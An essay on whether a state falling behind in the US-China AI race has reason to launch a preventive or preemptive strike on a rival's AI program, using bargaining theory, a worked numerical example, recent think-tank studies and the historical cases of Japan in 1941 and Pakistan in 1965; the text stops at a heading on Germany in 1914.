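# Would a state losing the AI race strike first? The incentives of trailing powers that fear being disabled

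## What a trailing AI power has reason to fear

An AI race is a contest between states to build the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. Since the mid-2020s, the phrase has mostly referred to competition between the United States and China. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach human-level AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both statements and argues that such a race could lead to war as well as defeat.

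The trailing power, a rival that is behind in advanced AI but still competing with the leader, has the most obvious reason to start a war over AI. It faces two dangers: the leader might pull so far ahead that nobody can ever catch up, or it might use its existing advantage to wreck the trailing program before the gap closes. These dangers invite different kinds of attack, although people often treat them as the same. What would reassure a government worried about one may do nothing for a government worried about the other.

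### What there is to attack

AI development depends on compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers both. To train a model, a developer uses the chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

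Computing power is much harder to obtain than a copy of a file. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American AI company OpenAI, puts the computing behind the largest current models at more than ten billion times that of the largest models of 2010. It roughly estimates that the United States has over five million GPUs, the processors that do most of this work, dedicated to AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about 2 percent of the country's GDP.

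Many AI developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Some definitions are stricter than others. Rendall and colleagues require performance at least as good as that of the most competent humans, while other writers require only human-level performance across a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people. Rendall and colleagues compare the possible gap to the one between people and "frogs or fieldmice".

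The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI that can do AI research can help build a successor that is better at it, which can then help build the next. If this loop runs fast enough to cause what is usually called an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could become one that no rival can close. Rendall and colleagues think the loop's early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do at the laboratories. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, which take time.

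A disabling attack is any cyber, covert or military action meant to stop or seriously delay a rival's AI program. The least visible attacks tamper with the data or code behind a training run, so that months of computing produce a faulty model and the developers may not know why. A bolder attacker could erase weights, damage a site's power supply or cooling, or target the researchers. The most overt attacks use bombs and missiles, and these already have a precedent. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) recounts how Iranian strikes hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

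This list excludes hostile acts that don't damage a rival's AI program. Refusing to sell chips to a rival only slows it down, and a spy who copies the weights leaves the victim's program running as before.

### Being overtaken and being attacked

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. Strategists call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. A government that expects its rival to gain such a lead has to consider that it may lose its say over its own future, even if the rival never attacks.

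A preventive strike is an attack launched to stop a later, unfavourable shift in power when no enemy attack is imminent. For example, a shopkeeper might burn down a half-built supermarket across the road because, once open, it would permanently take the shop's customers, even though the supermarket chain has threatened nobody.

Fear of attack, by contrast, can lead to a preemptive strike, which is launched because the attacker believes the other side is about to attack. Suppose two men are arguing outside a bar, and one swings first because he sees the other draw back a fist. He may have no objection to the other man's prospects in life, and he might well have gone home if the other man had lowered his fist.

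Likewise, a leading state that could prove it had no plans to attack would remove the reason for a preemptive strike, but the proof would do little to reassure a government that fears it will soon be powerless. A state considering a preventive strike acts on a forecast and can spend months choosing its moment, whereas a state that believes an attack is coming has perhaps days or hours. It acts on a reading of the enemy's intentions, which it can easily get wrong.

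If the leader in an AI race sees the trailing power catching up and fears being overtaken, it too has a motive to attack preventively. The trailing power, seeing this, has reason to expect an attack while it is still weaker. Closing the gap may therefore make the trailing power less safe for a while.

The strength of the preventive motive depends a good deal on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe a simple scenario with two nations. The leader can race ahead or sign an agreement that preserves rough parity. The other nation, which is permanently behind, can try to hobble the leader's AI or wait. If capabilities rise gradually as resources grow, the trailing nation loses by attacking and can live with the results of waiting. If capabilities jump, so that a small lead quickly becomes decisive, the case for attacking gets stronger because waiting may leave the trailing nation worse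 off than an attack would. Pruet and colleagues call this attack "preemptive", but the motive they describe is preventive, because nobody in their scenario is about to strike the trailing nation.

They also consider what they call "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. A leader whose models were superb at breaking into computers, and not much else, might be able to cripple a rival's data centres while still far from dominating the world. A trailing power could therefore be in danger of attack well before it was in danger of being overtaken for good.

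Rendall and colleagues likewise treat the two dangers separately, and they see reasons to doubt that the fear of being overtaken would lead to war. States have fought preventive wars when they thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That prediction fits a little awkwardly with the Trump remark quoted in the same paper. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's program. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were plainly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. They are less reassuring about the fear of a first strike. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence relies, while others think countermeasures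 would defeat any such attempt. Rendall and colleagues note that even if the worry is groundless, it could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

### The gap in December 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates that American frontier models are months ahead of China's. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest publicly released American models by some months. Public releases don't show the full capabilities of American laboratories. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they sell.

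The United States also leads in compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and the country builds projects faster than most others. Carnegie nonetheless calls the lead fragile. Grid capacity, permits and political opposition are holding back American construction, while China is mobilising to catch up.

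China is the trailing power, at least for now. It is less clear how much its leaders fear being overtaken. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes China's approach to AGI as a "messy and still-developing mix". AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

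A government that doubts AGI will be decisive has little reason to launch a preventive strike over coming second. It still has reason to fear being attacked if leaders in Washington think AGI would be decisive and might act on that belief.

### The open discussion of strikes

For some years, Americans have publicly discussed attacks on AI programs. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that countries should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, though he was worried about AI escaping human control and had no particular country in mind. The 2025 thesis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) holds that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Later that year, CNAS (2025) listed "military preemption" against anyone building AGI among the policies under debate.

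Stokes's study, published on August 27, 2026, brought the idea to a much wider audience. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program. He supposes, without forecasting it, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what Washington and Beijing would do. In one scenario, a surprise breakthrough means China reaches or nears AGI before the United States. He argues that Washington should then consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, even if China has not yet reached AGI.

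*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the official as writing that a "laggard state" could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the wording would fit China just as well.

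The proposal is more complicated than headlines such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) suggest. The study's executive summary recommends a milder step, an exercise in which officials rehearse when and how Washington might intervene to block a Chinese AGI. It also advises preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with Beijing. Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French trade-press article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Still, at an online event in early September he said that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, among others, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

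The proposal is odd because the United States, which would carry out the strike, is currently ahead. Stokes is planning for a day when it is not, and he casts it as the power being overtaken. A strike before China reaches AGI would be preventive in the strict sense, and William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, objected on that ground. He called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres over how China might or might not use them later.

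In China the same proposal looks like a threat from the stronger side. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), put the charge of recklessness in its headline. It described the study as using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure. Stokes is one analyst, and his recommendations are not American policy. But a Chinese planner considering whether the United States might attack China's AI program as it catches up can now cite a former White House official who wants Washington to prepare for that choice.

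### What the trailing power can do

Attacking is only one of four things a trailing power might do, and nothing so far suggests it is the likeliest.

A trailing power can race harder, with more money, more chips and more of its best engineers, in the hope of closing the gap before the leader can exploit it. Or it can try to gain time by cutting the testing and research meant to keep AI systems under human control. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the race itself drives developers to cut corners. A mistake might then harm everyone, including the trailing power.

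The remaining choice is to wait and bargain. The trailing power accepts that it is behind, protects what it has and seeks an agreement that limits what the leader can do with its lead. Some diplomacy has begun. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. But bargaining requires the leader to give something up. Pruet and colleagues point out that AI brings benefits beyond defence, so even a leader that feared nobody would have reason to keep its lead.

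## Why a state that is falling behind may prefer war now

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep, so both should do better by bargaining. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that two rational governments would both prefer to a risky and destructive war. A theory of war therefore has to explain why governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

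The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates the puzzle with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. Strongland would win a war between them 80 percent of the time. If they divide the disputed prize 80 to 20, each gets about what it could expect from fighting, without a war. If each country would also lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, Strongland could expect 70 percent of the prize from a war and Weakville 10 percent. Any deal that gives Weakville between 10 and 30 percent would then leave both better off than a war would.

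Fearon finds two convincing reasons why governments might still fail to reach such a deal. First, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. Second, both sides may see a good deal but have no way to ensure that it will be kept. Fearon finds a third explanation, that the prize cannot be divided, less compelling. The essay about Strongland argues that bluffing and unenforceable deals could both cause a war as one state nears superintelligence, and that unenforceable deals are the greater worry.

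Political scientists call this a commitment problem because a rising state cannot bind itself now to refrain from using its greater power later. Even if its leaders' promises are sincere, no court can hold them or their successors to those promises. Similarly, if two brothers run a farm by informal agreement and the elder is about to become its sole legal owner, the younger may insist on splitting the farm this year, at a loss to both, because next year he will depend entirely on his brother's goodwill.

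Fearon argues that preventive war comes from this inability to commit, and that unequal growth alone would not cause it. If promises were binding, the rising state could compensate the other for staying at peace. Robert Powell, another political scientist, took up the problem in 2006, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his work as the standard example of how a shift in power can make a negotiation fail even when neither side is hiding anything. It can fail because the rising state may have too little to offer now to make up for what it will take later.

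### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a trailing power are fighting over a prize that is worth 1 per period, for N periods, to whoever holds it. The leader would win a war today with probability p, and a war in any later period with a higher probability q. The winner keeps the prize for all the remaining periods. The trailing power loses c by going to war, whether it wins or not.

If the trailing power fights now, it can expect N(1 − p) − c.

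If it waits, the best it can hope for today is that the leader concedes the whole prize, which is worth 1. In the next period the leader is stronger, and it will offer only enough to keep the trailing power from fighting then. That amount is (N − 1)(1 − q) − c, or nothing at all if the sum is negative. So the trailing power prefers war now when

N(1 − p) − c > 1 + max(0, (N − 1)(1 − q) − c).

Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 60 to 90 percent (p = 0.6, q = 0.9), four periods are at stake, each worth 1, and war costs 0.3. For the trailing power, fighting now is worth 4 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.3. Waiting is worth only 1, even if the leader concedes everything it can today, because the remaining three periods are worth 3 × 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. The trailing power therefore fights now.

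Both sides would do better than war if the leader handed over 40 percent of the prize in every period. The trailing power would collect 1.6 in total and the leader 2.4. The leader would gain from this deal as long as war would do it any damage. But the trailing power can foresee in the first period that once the second begins, it will no longer be able to gain by fighting, and the leader will have no reason to keep handing over the 40 percent.

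Small changes to the numbers are enough to restore peace:

| Case | Fighting now | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above (p = 0.6, q = 0.9, N = 4, c = 0.3) | 1.3 | 1.0 | War |
| War costs 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Peace |
| Only two periods are at stake | 0.5 | 1.0 | Peace |
| The leader gets no stronger (q = 0.6) | 1.3 | 1.9 | Peace |
| The leader would already win 80 percent of the time (p = 0.8) | 0.5 | 1.0 | Peace |

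The prospect of decline drives the trailing power to war. If the leader gets no stronger, the trailing power is just as weak as in the first case but has no reason to fight. A declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect the leader to attack. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a short teaching guide, explains that the two states will settle peacefully once the shift is over, because war would still harm both. The declining state fights now to avoid the terms of that settlement.

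### Why weak states need a cheap war

The last case in the table matters most for AI, because a trailing AI power is already weaker than its rival and still losing ground. In the usual account of preventive war, the declining state is still the stronger one when it strikes. With a 40 percent chance of winning, the trailing power fights if the war costs less than 0.6, or 15 percent of everything at stake. With a 20 percent chance, it won't fight with four periods at stake, even if the war costs nothing. At the original cost of 0.3, war would make sense only with at least ten periods at stake.

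A state that is already weak therefore has reason to start a war only if it expects to lose little by fighting and cares about benefits far in the future. Because its chance of winning is small, the benefits of victory would have to last a very long time to justify the attempt.

People who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage believe, almost by definition, that the winner would keep its position indefinitely. A trailing state that shares this view would weigh war now against a lasting loss. It is harder to believe that the war would do little damage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, suggests that a government might persuade itself that a limited attack on the leader's program would lead only to a limited war. The government would also have to attack before the superintelligence existed. Misjudging how far the war would escalate is dangerous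 because it could become nuclear.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that the expected losses from fighting decide whether a declining state goes to war. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee compares twelve shifts in power among great powers between 1860 and 1945. Lee argues that war is likely if the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which aims at a quick decision, and that the shift will pass peacefully if that state can only wear its enemy down by attrition. The outcome matched this prediction in the large majority of cases. However, twelve cases are not many, and a state that already wants war may look for a quick way to win one.

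### Whether the leader could make a promise that binds

The worked example assumes that the leader's promises are worthless after the first period. Patell and Guest, who ask how the United States might reassure its rivals, explain why AI makes this assumption harder to avoid than usual. They use "trampling" to describe what the rivals fear most, that a country with an overwhelming lead in AI would use it to threaten their survival.

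One obstacle to a credible promise is the size of the shift in power. A government can normally back a promise by risking something, such as money or its reputation, but it must stand to lose more than it would gain by breaking the promise. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that would be painful to lose today might be trivial by the time the promise came due. A government's good behaviour now is also weak evidence of how it will behave later, because other countries can still push back now.

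The officials who make a promise may also be out of office when it has to be kept, and those who stay may want more power as more comes within reach. No official has ever held the kind of power in question, so a rival has no precedent to judge by and may assume the worst.

Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that AGI could itself help countries make binding commitments. But the trailing power makes its choice before the balance of power shifts, and AGI that arrives with the shift may come too late to reassure it.

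### When nobody is sure the shift is coming

In the example, both sides know that the leader's chance of winning will jump to 90 percent, but no government knows this kind of thing about AI. Suppose the trailing power thinks the jump may never happen, and that the leader's chance will stay at 60 percent if it doesn't. Waiting is worth 1 if the jump happens and 1.9 if it doesn't. Since fighting is worth 1.3, the trailing power should fight only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the jump will happen.

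Patell and Guest list three things a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to trample other states. A government that thought each of these was 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at only about 51 percent, so it could be quite alarmed about AI and still have good reason to wait rather than attack.

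Doubt about whether a rival is arming can lead to war. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro note that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. If everyone can see that decision, peace holds, because a state that wants to arm knows that doing so would provoke a war. If it can arm in secret, it may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Fearing this, the rivals may attack without firm evidence that it is arming. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that was not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

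Two papers by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe examine how such fears develop as a new weapon spreads. *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) finds that when one side already has the weapon, war becomes more likely if the other's attempt to acquire it looks likely to succeed and would cause a large and lasting shift in power. When neither side has it, war becomes more likely if one is clearly ahead in the search. In their 2016 paper on nuclear proliferation, one state works on a bomb while the other has only imperfect intelligence about its progress. The second state must decide whether to attack based on an estimate of how close the program is to succeeding, which can be badly wrong.

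AI programs are harder to monitor than most weapons programs. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about who was ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. Both could then expect to win, which would add a private-information problem to the commitment problem. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

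So uncertainty can make an attack more or less likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a study of how states might respond to a rival's AI program, says that doubts about AGI might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage governments from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The discouraging effect is probably stronger for a trailing power, because a strong state can recover from attacking on a mistaken suspicion, while a needless war might be the worst mistake a weak state could make.

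### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this theory to AI most fully in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, published by RAND. They set aside whether AGI is coming soon and ask what the political consequences would be if it were.

Their framework has four variables. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes them:

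- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how effective the available preventive strategies are;
- what those strategies cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival appears to be, where conflict includes excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

The shift, the effectiveness of an attack and its cost all have rough counterparts in the worked example, as the jump from p to q, the trailing power's chance of winning and c. The perceived inevitability of conflict does something different, and it can change the result completely. Suppose the trailing power is certain that the leader will attack in the next period whatever happens. Fighting now is worth 1.6 − c, and waiting is worth 1.3 − c. The cost is the same on both sides, so it drops out. A government that sees war as unavoidable will prefer to have it early, and the expense that would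 otherwise hold it back no longer counts for anything. (A war that might destroy the country is another matter, since even a year's delay would then be worth having.)

According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is more likely if governments believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Even then, a government would have to believe that it could use force without setting off a general war that might leave it just as badly off. If it believed all this, they write, it might risk an attack.

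These many conditions help explain Burdette and Demelash's main finding. After working through three scenarios for how preventive pressure might lead to war, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. This is an expert judgement, since there are no past AGI races to base an estimate on, and other experts disagree. Patell and Guest place it at the low end of published views, with Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors on the MAIM thesis, which concerns mutual sabotage, at the high end.

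Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. They compare preventive wars in the working paper and preventive attacks, which need not lead to war, in the RAND version.

### On either side of a monopoly

If that finding is right, a trailing power is more likely to be the victim of a preventive attack than to launch one.

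The worked example suggests why. In the reverse case, the leader has AGI and would win a war today 90 percent of the time, but its chance will fall to 60 percent next period, when its rival catches up. Even if the trailing power conceded everything for one period, the leader would gain from any war that cost it less than 2.6, compared with a limit of 0.6 for the trailing power in the original example. The shift in power is the same size in both cases, but the leader can bear more than four times the cost because it is much more likely to win.

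A state with a monopoly on AGI also has a much better idea of what it would lose if a rival had AGI too, because it knows what the technology can do. Before anyone has AGI, a government that wants to attack has to persuade itself that a speculative technology will be decisive. But the state with the monopoly might discover that AGI is less useful in war than people had hoped, and it would then have less to protect.

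The danger to a trailing power therefore changes over time. While neither side has AGI, the trailing power may be tempted to attack, but the war would be expensive and the threat uncertain. Once the leader has AGI, the trailing power has probably missed its best chance to prevent the monopoly. It is then most at risk of being attacked as it nears AGI itself.

The trailing power might try to get through that period by hiding its progress. But by Debs and Monteiro's argument, a leader that knows its rival might be hiding something has reason to attack on suspicion. Stopping short of AGI would be safer in one respect, but it would leave the trailing power dependent on the leader's goodwill, which is what created the commitment problem.

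A government can foresee all this. If it is convinced that the leader would attack a rival on the verge of AGI, and it has no intention of giving up, it may come to see war as inevitable. The losses it would suffer in a war will then do less to deter it from striking early. The prospect of an attack by the leader thus makes a strike by the trailing power, the less likely of the two, somewhat more likely. The size of this effect depends on whether the trailing power expects an attack or only thinks one possible. The low overall probability that Burdette and Demelash report is a reason to think that most governments would see an attack as only a possibility.

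### If AI spreads slowly

Many people doubt that AI will change the balance of power suddenly enough to give trailing states a reason to attack. According to Clark's account of the RAND study, slow diffusion of AI through economies and armies lowers the risk of preventive attack because states that are behind may feel they still have time to catch up.

The worked example supports this. Suppose the leader's chance of winning still rises from 60 to 90 percent, but gradually: 60, 70, 80 and then 90 percent over the four periods. The trailing power could still get 1.3 by fighting at the start, but the leader can now match that with concessions of 0.7 in the first period, 0.5 in the second, 0.1 in the third and nothing in the last. At each stage the trailing power does at least as well by accepting as by fighting, because it will still be strong enough in the next period to insist on the next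 concession. The trailing power ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but without a war, and neither side has to trust the other.

So under this theory, a state that is falling behind has reason to attack only if the shift in power is fast as well as large. A technology that transforms the world over thirty years may never make war look better than waiting.

AI could also spread quickly to rivals, which would keep the gap small. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not make a country supreme, because power depends on the gap in capabilities. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, the paper argues, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any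 advantage short-lived. Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect to catch up in AI eventually, or to gain some other strategic advantage, and so might need reassurance for only a few years.

These are good reasons to think a preventive war over AI is unlikely, but they do not rule one out. The incentive to strike early depends on shifts in the chance of winning a war, and that chance can change faster than the economy. A model that is exceptionally good at breaking into military networks could be useful within weeks, even if AI takes decades to change how hospitals and factories work.

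Slow progress can also be dangerous. In the RAND collection that includes Brundage's warning about cut corners, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time may be a long period before AGI when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions and can easily miscalculate. Kreps therefore thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. This seems to conflict with the stepwise example, in which slow progress keeps the peace, but both sides in that example can see each step. If they can't, the trailing power may mistake a small step for the start of a jump.

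Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, argues more generally that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state. Some evidence for this comes from exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that those who thought AGI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. People in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences, so they may be bolder than real officials. But they all responded to the same imaginary events, and their beliefs about AGI affected how far they were willing to go.

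## Weaker states that went to war to stop a widening gap

Some weak states have attacked stronger ones, although the theory gives them few good reasons to do so. The conclusion to T. V. Paul's *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994) compares six such wars. A review by Martin Malin lists them: Japan attacked Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941, China entered the Korean War in 1950, Pakistan sent forces into Kashmir in 1965, Egypt tried to win back the Sinai in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falklands in 1982.

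Paul scored each case from 0 to 10 on four factors: the attacker's strategy, recent changes in its offensive strength, its alliances with great powers, and who held power at home. He also scored occasions when leaders considered war and held back. Strategy seemed to matter most. The attackers planned to seize a limited gain and leave the stronger side to decide whether getting it back was worth a long war. The scores are one scholar's judgement, and six wars are a small sample. Still, the finding helps explain why a weak state might take the risk. The trailing power in the last section's worked example had to win a war outright to gain anything, but Paul's attackers hoped to gain something without an outright win.

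### Japan, 1941

In 1941 the United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and Japan was bogged down in a long war in China. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), published by the US Army War College, traces how Japan came to attack the United States anyway.

On July 2, Japan's leaders approved a move into southern Indochina, a step towards the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia, and accepted that it might mean war with Britain and the United States. President Franklin Roosevelt responded on July 26 by freezing Japanese assets. He wanted a limited embargo he could bargain with, but hardliners in the State and Treasury departments refused every licence and permit Japan needed to buy oil. When Roosevelt discovered in August that exports had stopped completely, he let the ban stand, which left Japan without 80 percent of its oil supply.

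The embargo gave Japanese leaders a deadline. On September 6 the head of the national planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, told a conference attended by the emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister in October, thought the armed forces had two years before their ships stopped moving. He feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" if it just waited.

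The navy's second reason to hurry was that the US Congress had voted in July 1940 to enlarge the American fleet by 70 percent. In late 1941 Japan's fleet had 70 percent of the tonnage of the whole American navy, but Japanese planners expected that share to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent by 1944. Record considers the forecast correct. In the Pacific, Japan was briefly ahead, with ten aircraft carriers to America's three.

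*Japan's Decision for War*, Louis Morton's chapter in a US Army history, shows how these pressures led Japan's leaders to set deadlines. In September they gave diplomacy until early October. The army and navy chiefs then asked for a decision by October 15, because fuel was dwindling, the best season for operations was near, and a delay of many months might let the Soviet Union attack Manchuria. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye begged Tojo, then war minister, to give way temporarily over China. Tojo refused, and Konoye resigned. Tojo's new government set a deadline of November 25, then moved it to November 29.

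A settlement would have required Japan to leave China and Indochina, and Japanese officials doubted that American demands would end there. A paper that the war and navy ministries prepared for the September conference argued that the United States would grow stronger even if Japan made concessions, and that it "is sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". This argument is a clear example of what political scientists call the commitment problem.

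Few of Japan's decision-makers thought it could win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Konoye in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", and had no confidence beyond that. The raid was meant to keep the American Pacific Fleet out of the way for at least six months while Japan seized Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Japan then planned to fortify a ring of islands, use the resources of the territory it had conquered, and negotiate. Morton found no sign in the plans that Japan intended to invade the United States.

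The weak point of Japan's plan was how to end the war, which the September paper called "very difficult to predict". The paper said that American opinion might change or Britain might surrender to Germany. Many officers believed that Americans were too soft and divided to keep fighting after a severe first blow. The army had never seriously studied the United States as an enemy and regarded a war with it as the navy's business.

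The raid on December 7 damaged only two of the eight battleships at Pearl Harbor beyond repair. It missed the carriers, which were elsewhere, and left the fuel tanks and workshops largely intact. It ended serious American opposition to entering the war. The United States built 8,812 naval vessels during the war, compared with Japan's 589. Japan surrendered in 1945 and lost the empire it had fought to keep.

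Japanese leaders expected a long war with heavy losses, whereas the theory says a weak state needs to expect light ones. They seem to have chosen war because they believed it was coming anyway, which, as the worked example showed, takes the losses from fighting out of the comparison. They were probably too sure of this. Army planners had favoured starting in Malaya and bypassing the Philippines, hoping to delay American entry. The navy objected that American forces in the Philippines would then sit across Japan's supply lines, and its leaders insisted that the United States would fight for Britain in any case. Record notes that they seem to have given no thought to how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war over British and Dutch colonies.

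There is also some dispute about whether Japan was declining at all. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count it as weak but rising, and point out that the standard bargaining models predict that a rising state will keep the peace and let its power grow. Japan's army more than doubled in size between 1936 and 1941, but the country's prospects against the United States got much worse once the embargo and the American shipbuilding program were under way. Both were partly responses to Japan's expansion, so Japan looks like a rising state that provoked a stronger one into blocking its rise.

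### Pakistan, 1965

Pakistan went to war over Kashmir, which both it and India had claimed since independence in 1947. India had been rearming with foreign help since losing a border war to China in 1962. In July 1964 Pakistan's president, Ayub, complained in *Letter From President Ayub to President Johnson* that the United States had just offered India twice as much military aid for the coming year as in previous years, and had led India to expect aid on that scale for five years.

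The gap between India and Pakistan was already large. Paul's chapter *The Pakistani offensive in Kashmir, 1965* puts India's forces at 870,000 men and Pakistan's at 230,000, and India's advantage in overall military and industrial strength at 5 to 1. But India had to keep six of its sixteen divisions on the Chinese border, which left ten to face Pakistan's seven in the west. Some of Pakistan's equipment was also newer than India's. American aid had modernised four of Pakistan's infantry divisions and one and a half armoured divisions by early 1965, according to USI of India's *1965 Indo-Pak War*.

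*'Just Another Border Incident'* (2019), an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, describes four assumptions behind the strategy of Ayub and his foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. They expected India's arms imports to end Pakistan's advantage and rule out a military solution by the end of the 1960s. They also thought Kashmir was ripe for rebellion and that India had no appetite for another war. Finally, Ayub counted on the United States and Britain, which wanted a stable South Asia, to limit India's retaliation.

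On August 5, 1965, Pakistan began sending soldiers disguised as irregulars into Indian-held Kashmir to start an uprising. Open Magazine's *1965 War* puts their number at over 5,000 and mentions estimates as high as 15,000. Even if the uprising failed, the operation might draw international attention and lead to serious negotiations. Pakistan also planned a conventional attack towards the town of Akhnoor to cut Kashmir off from the rest of India. Military Wiki's *Indo-Pakistani War of 1965* quotes a remark reportedly showing that Ayub thought Indian morale would not survive "more than a couple of hard blows". This sounds much like what Japanese officers had thought of Americans.

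All four assumptions were wrong. Local people alerted the Indian army to the infiltrators, and the uprising never came. When Pakistan attacked towards Akhnoor on September 1, India widened the war by invading Pakistan itself near Lahore. The United States cut off arms to both countries, which hurt Pakistan more because its army depended on American equipment. A ceasefire followed within weeks, and both armies returned to their old positions under an agreement signed at Tashkent in January 1966. *Recounting 1965* (2015), an Indian account, calls the conflict a "stalemate of a war".

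Pakistan fits the theory better than Japan does. Its leaders thought they could fight without heavy losses because their aim was limited, their local force could compete, and outsiders would stop the fighting before it escalated. Ayub was willing to start a small war because he thought he could avoid a large one.

### Germany, 1914: a strong state in decline

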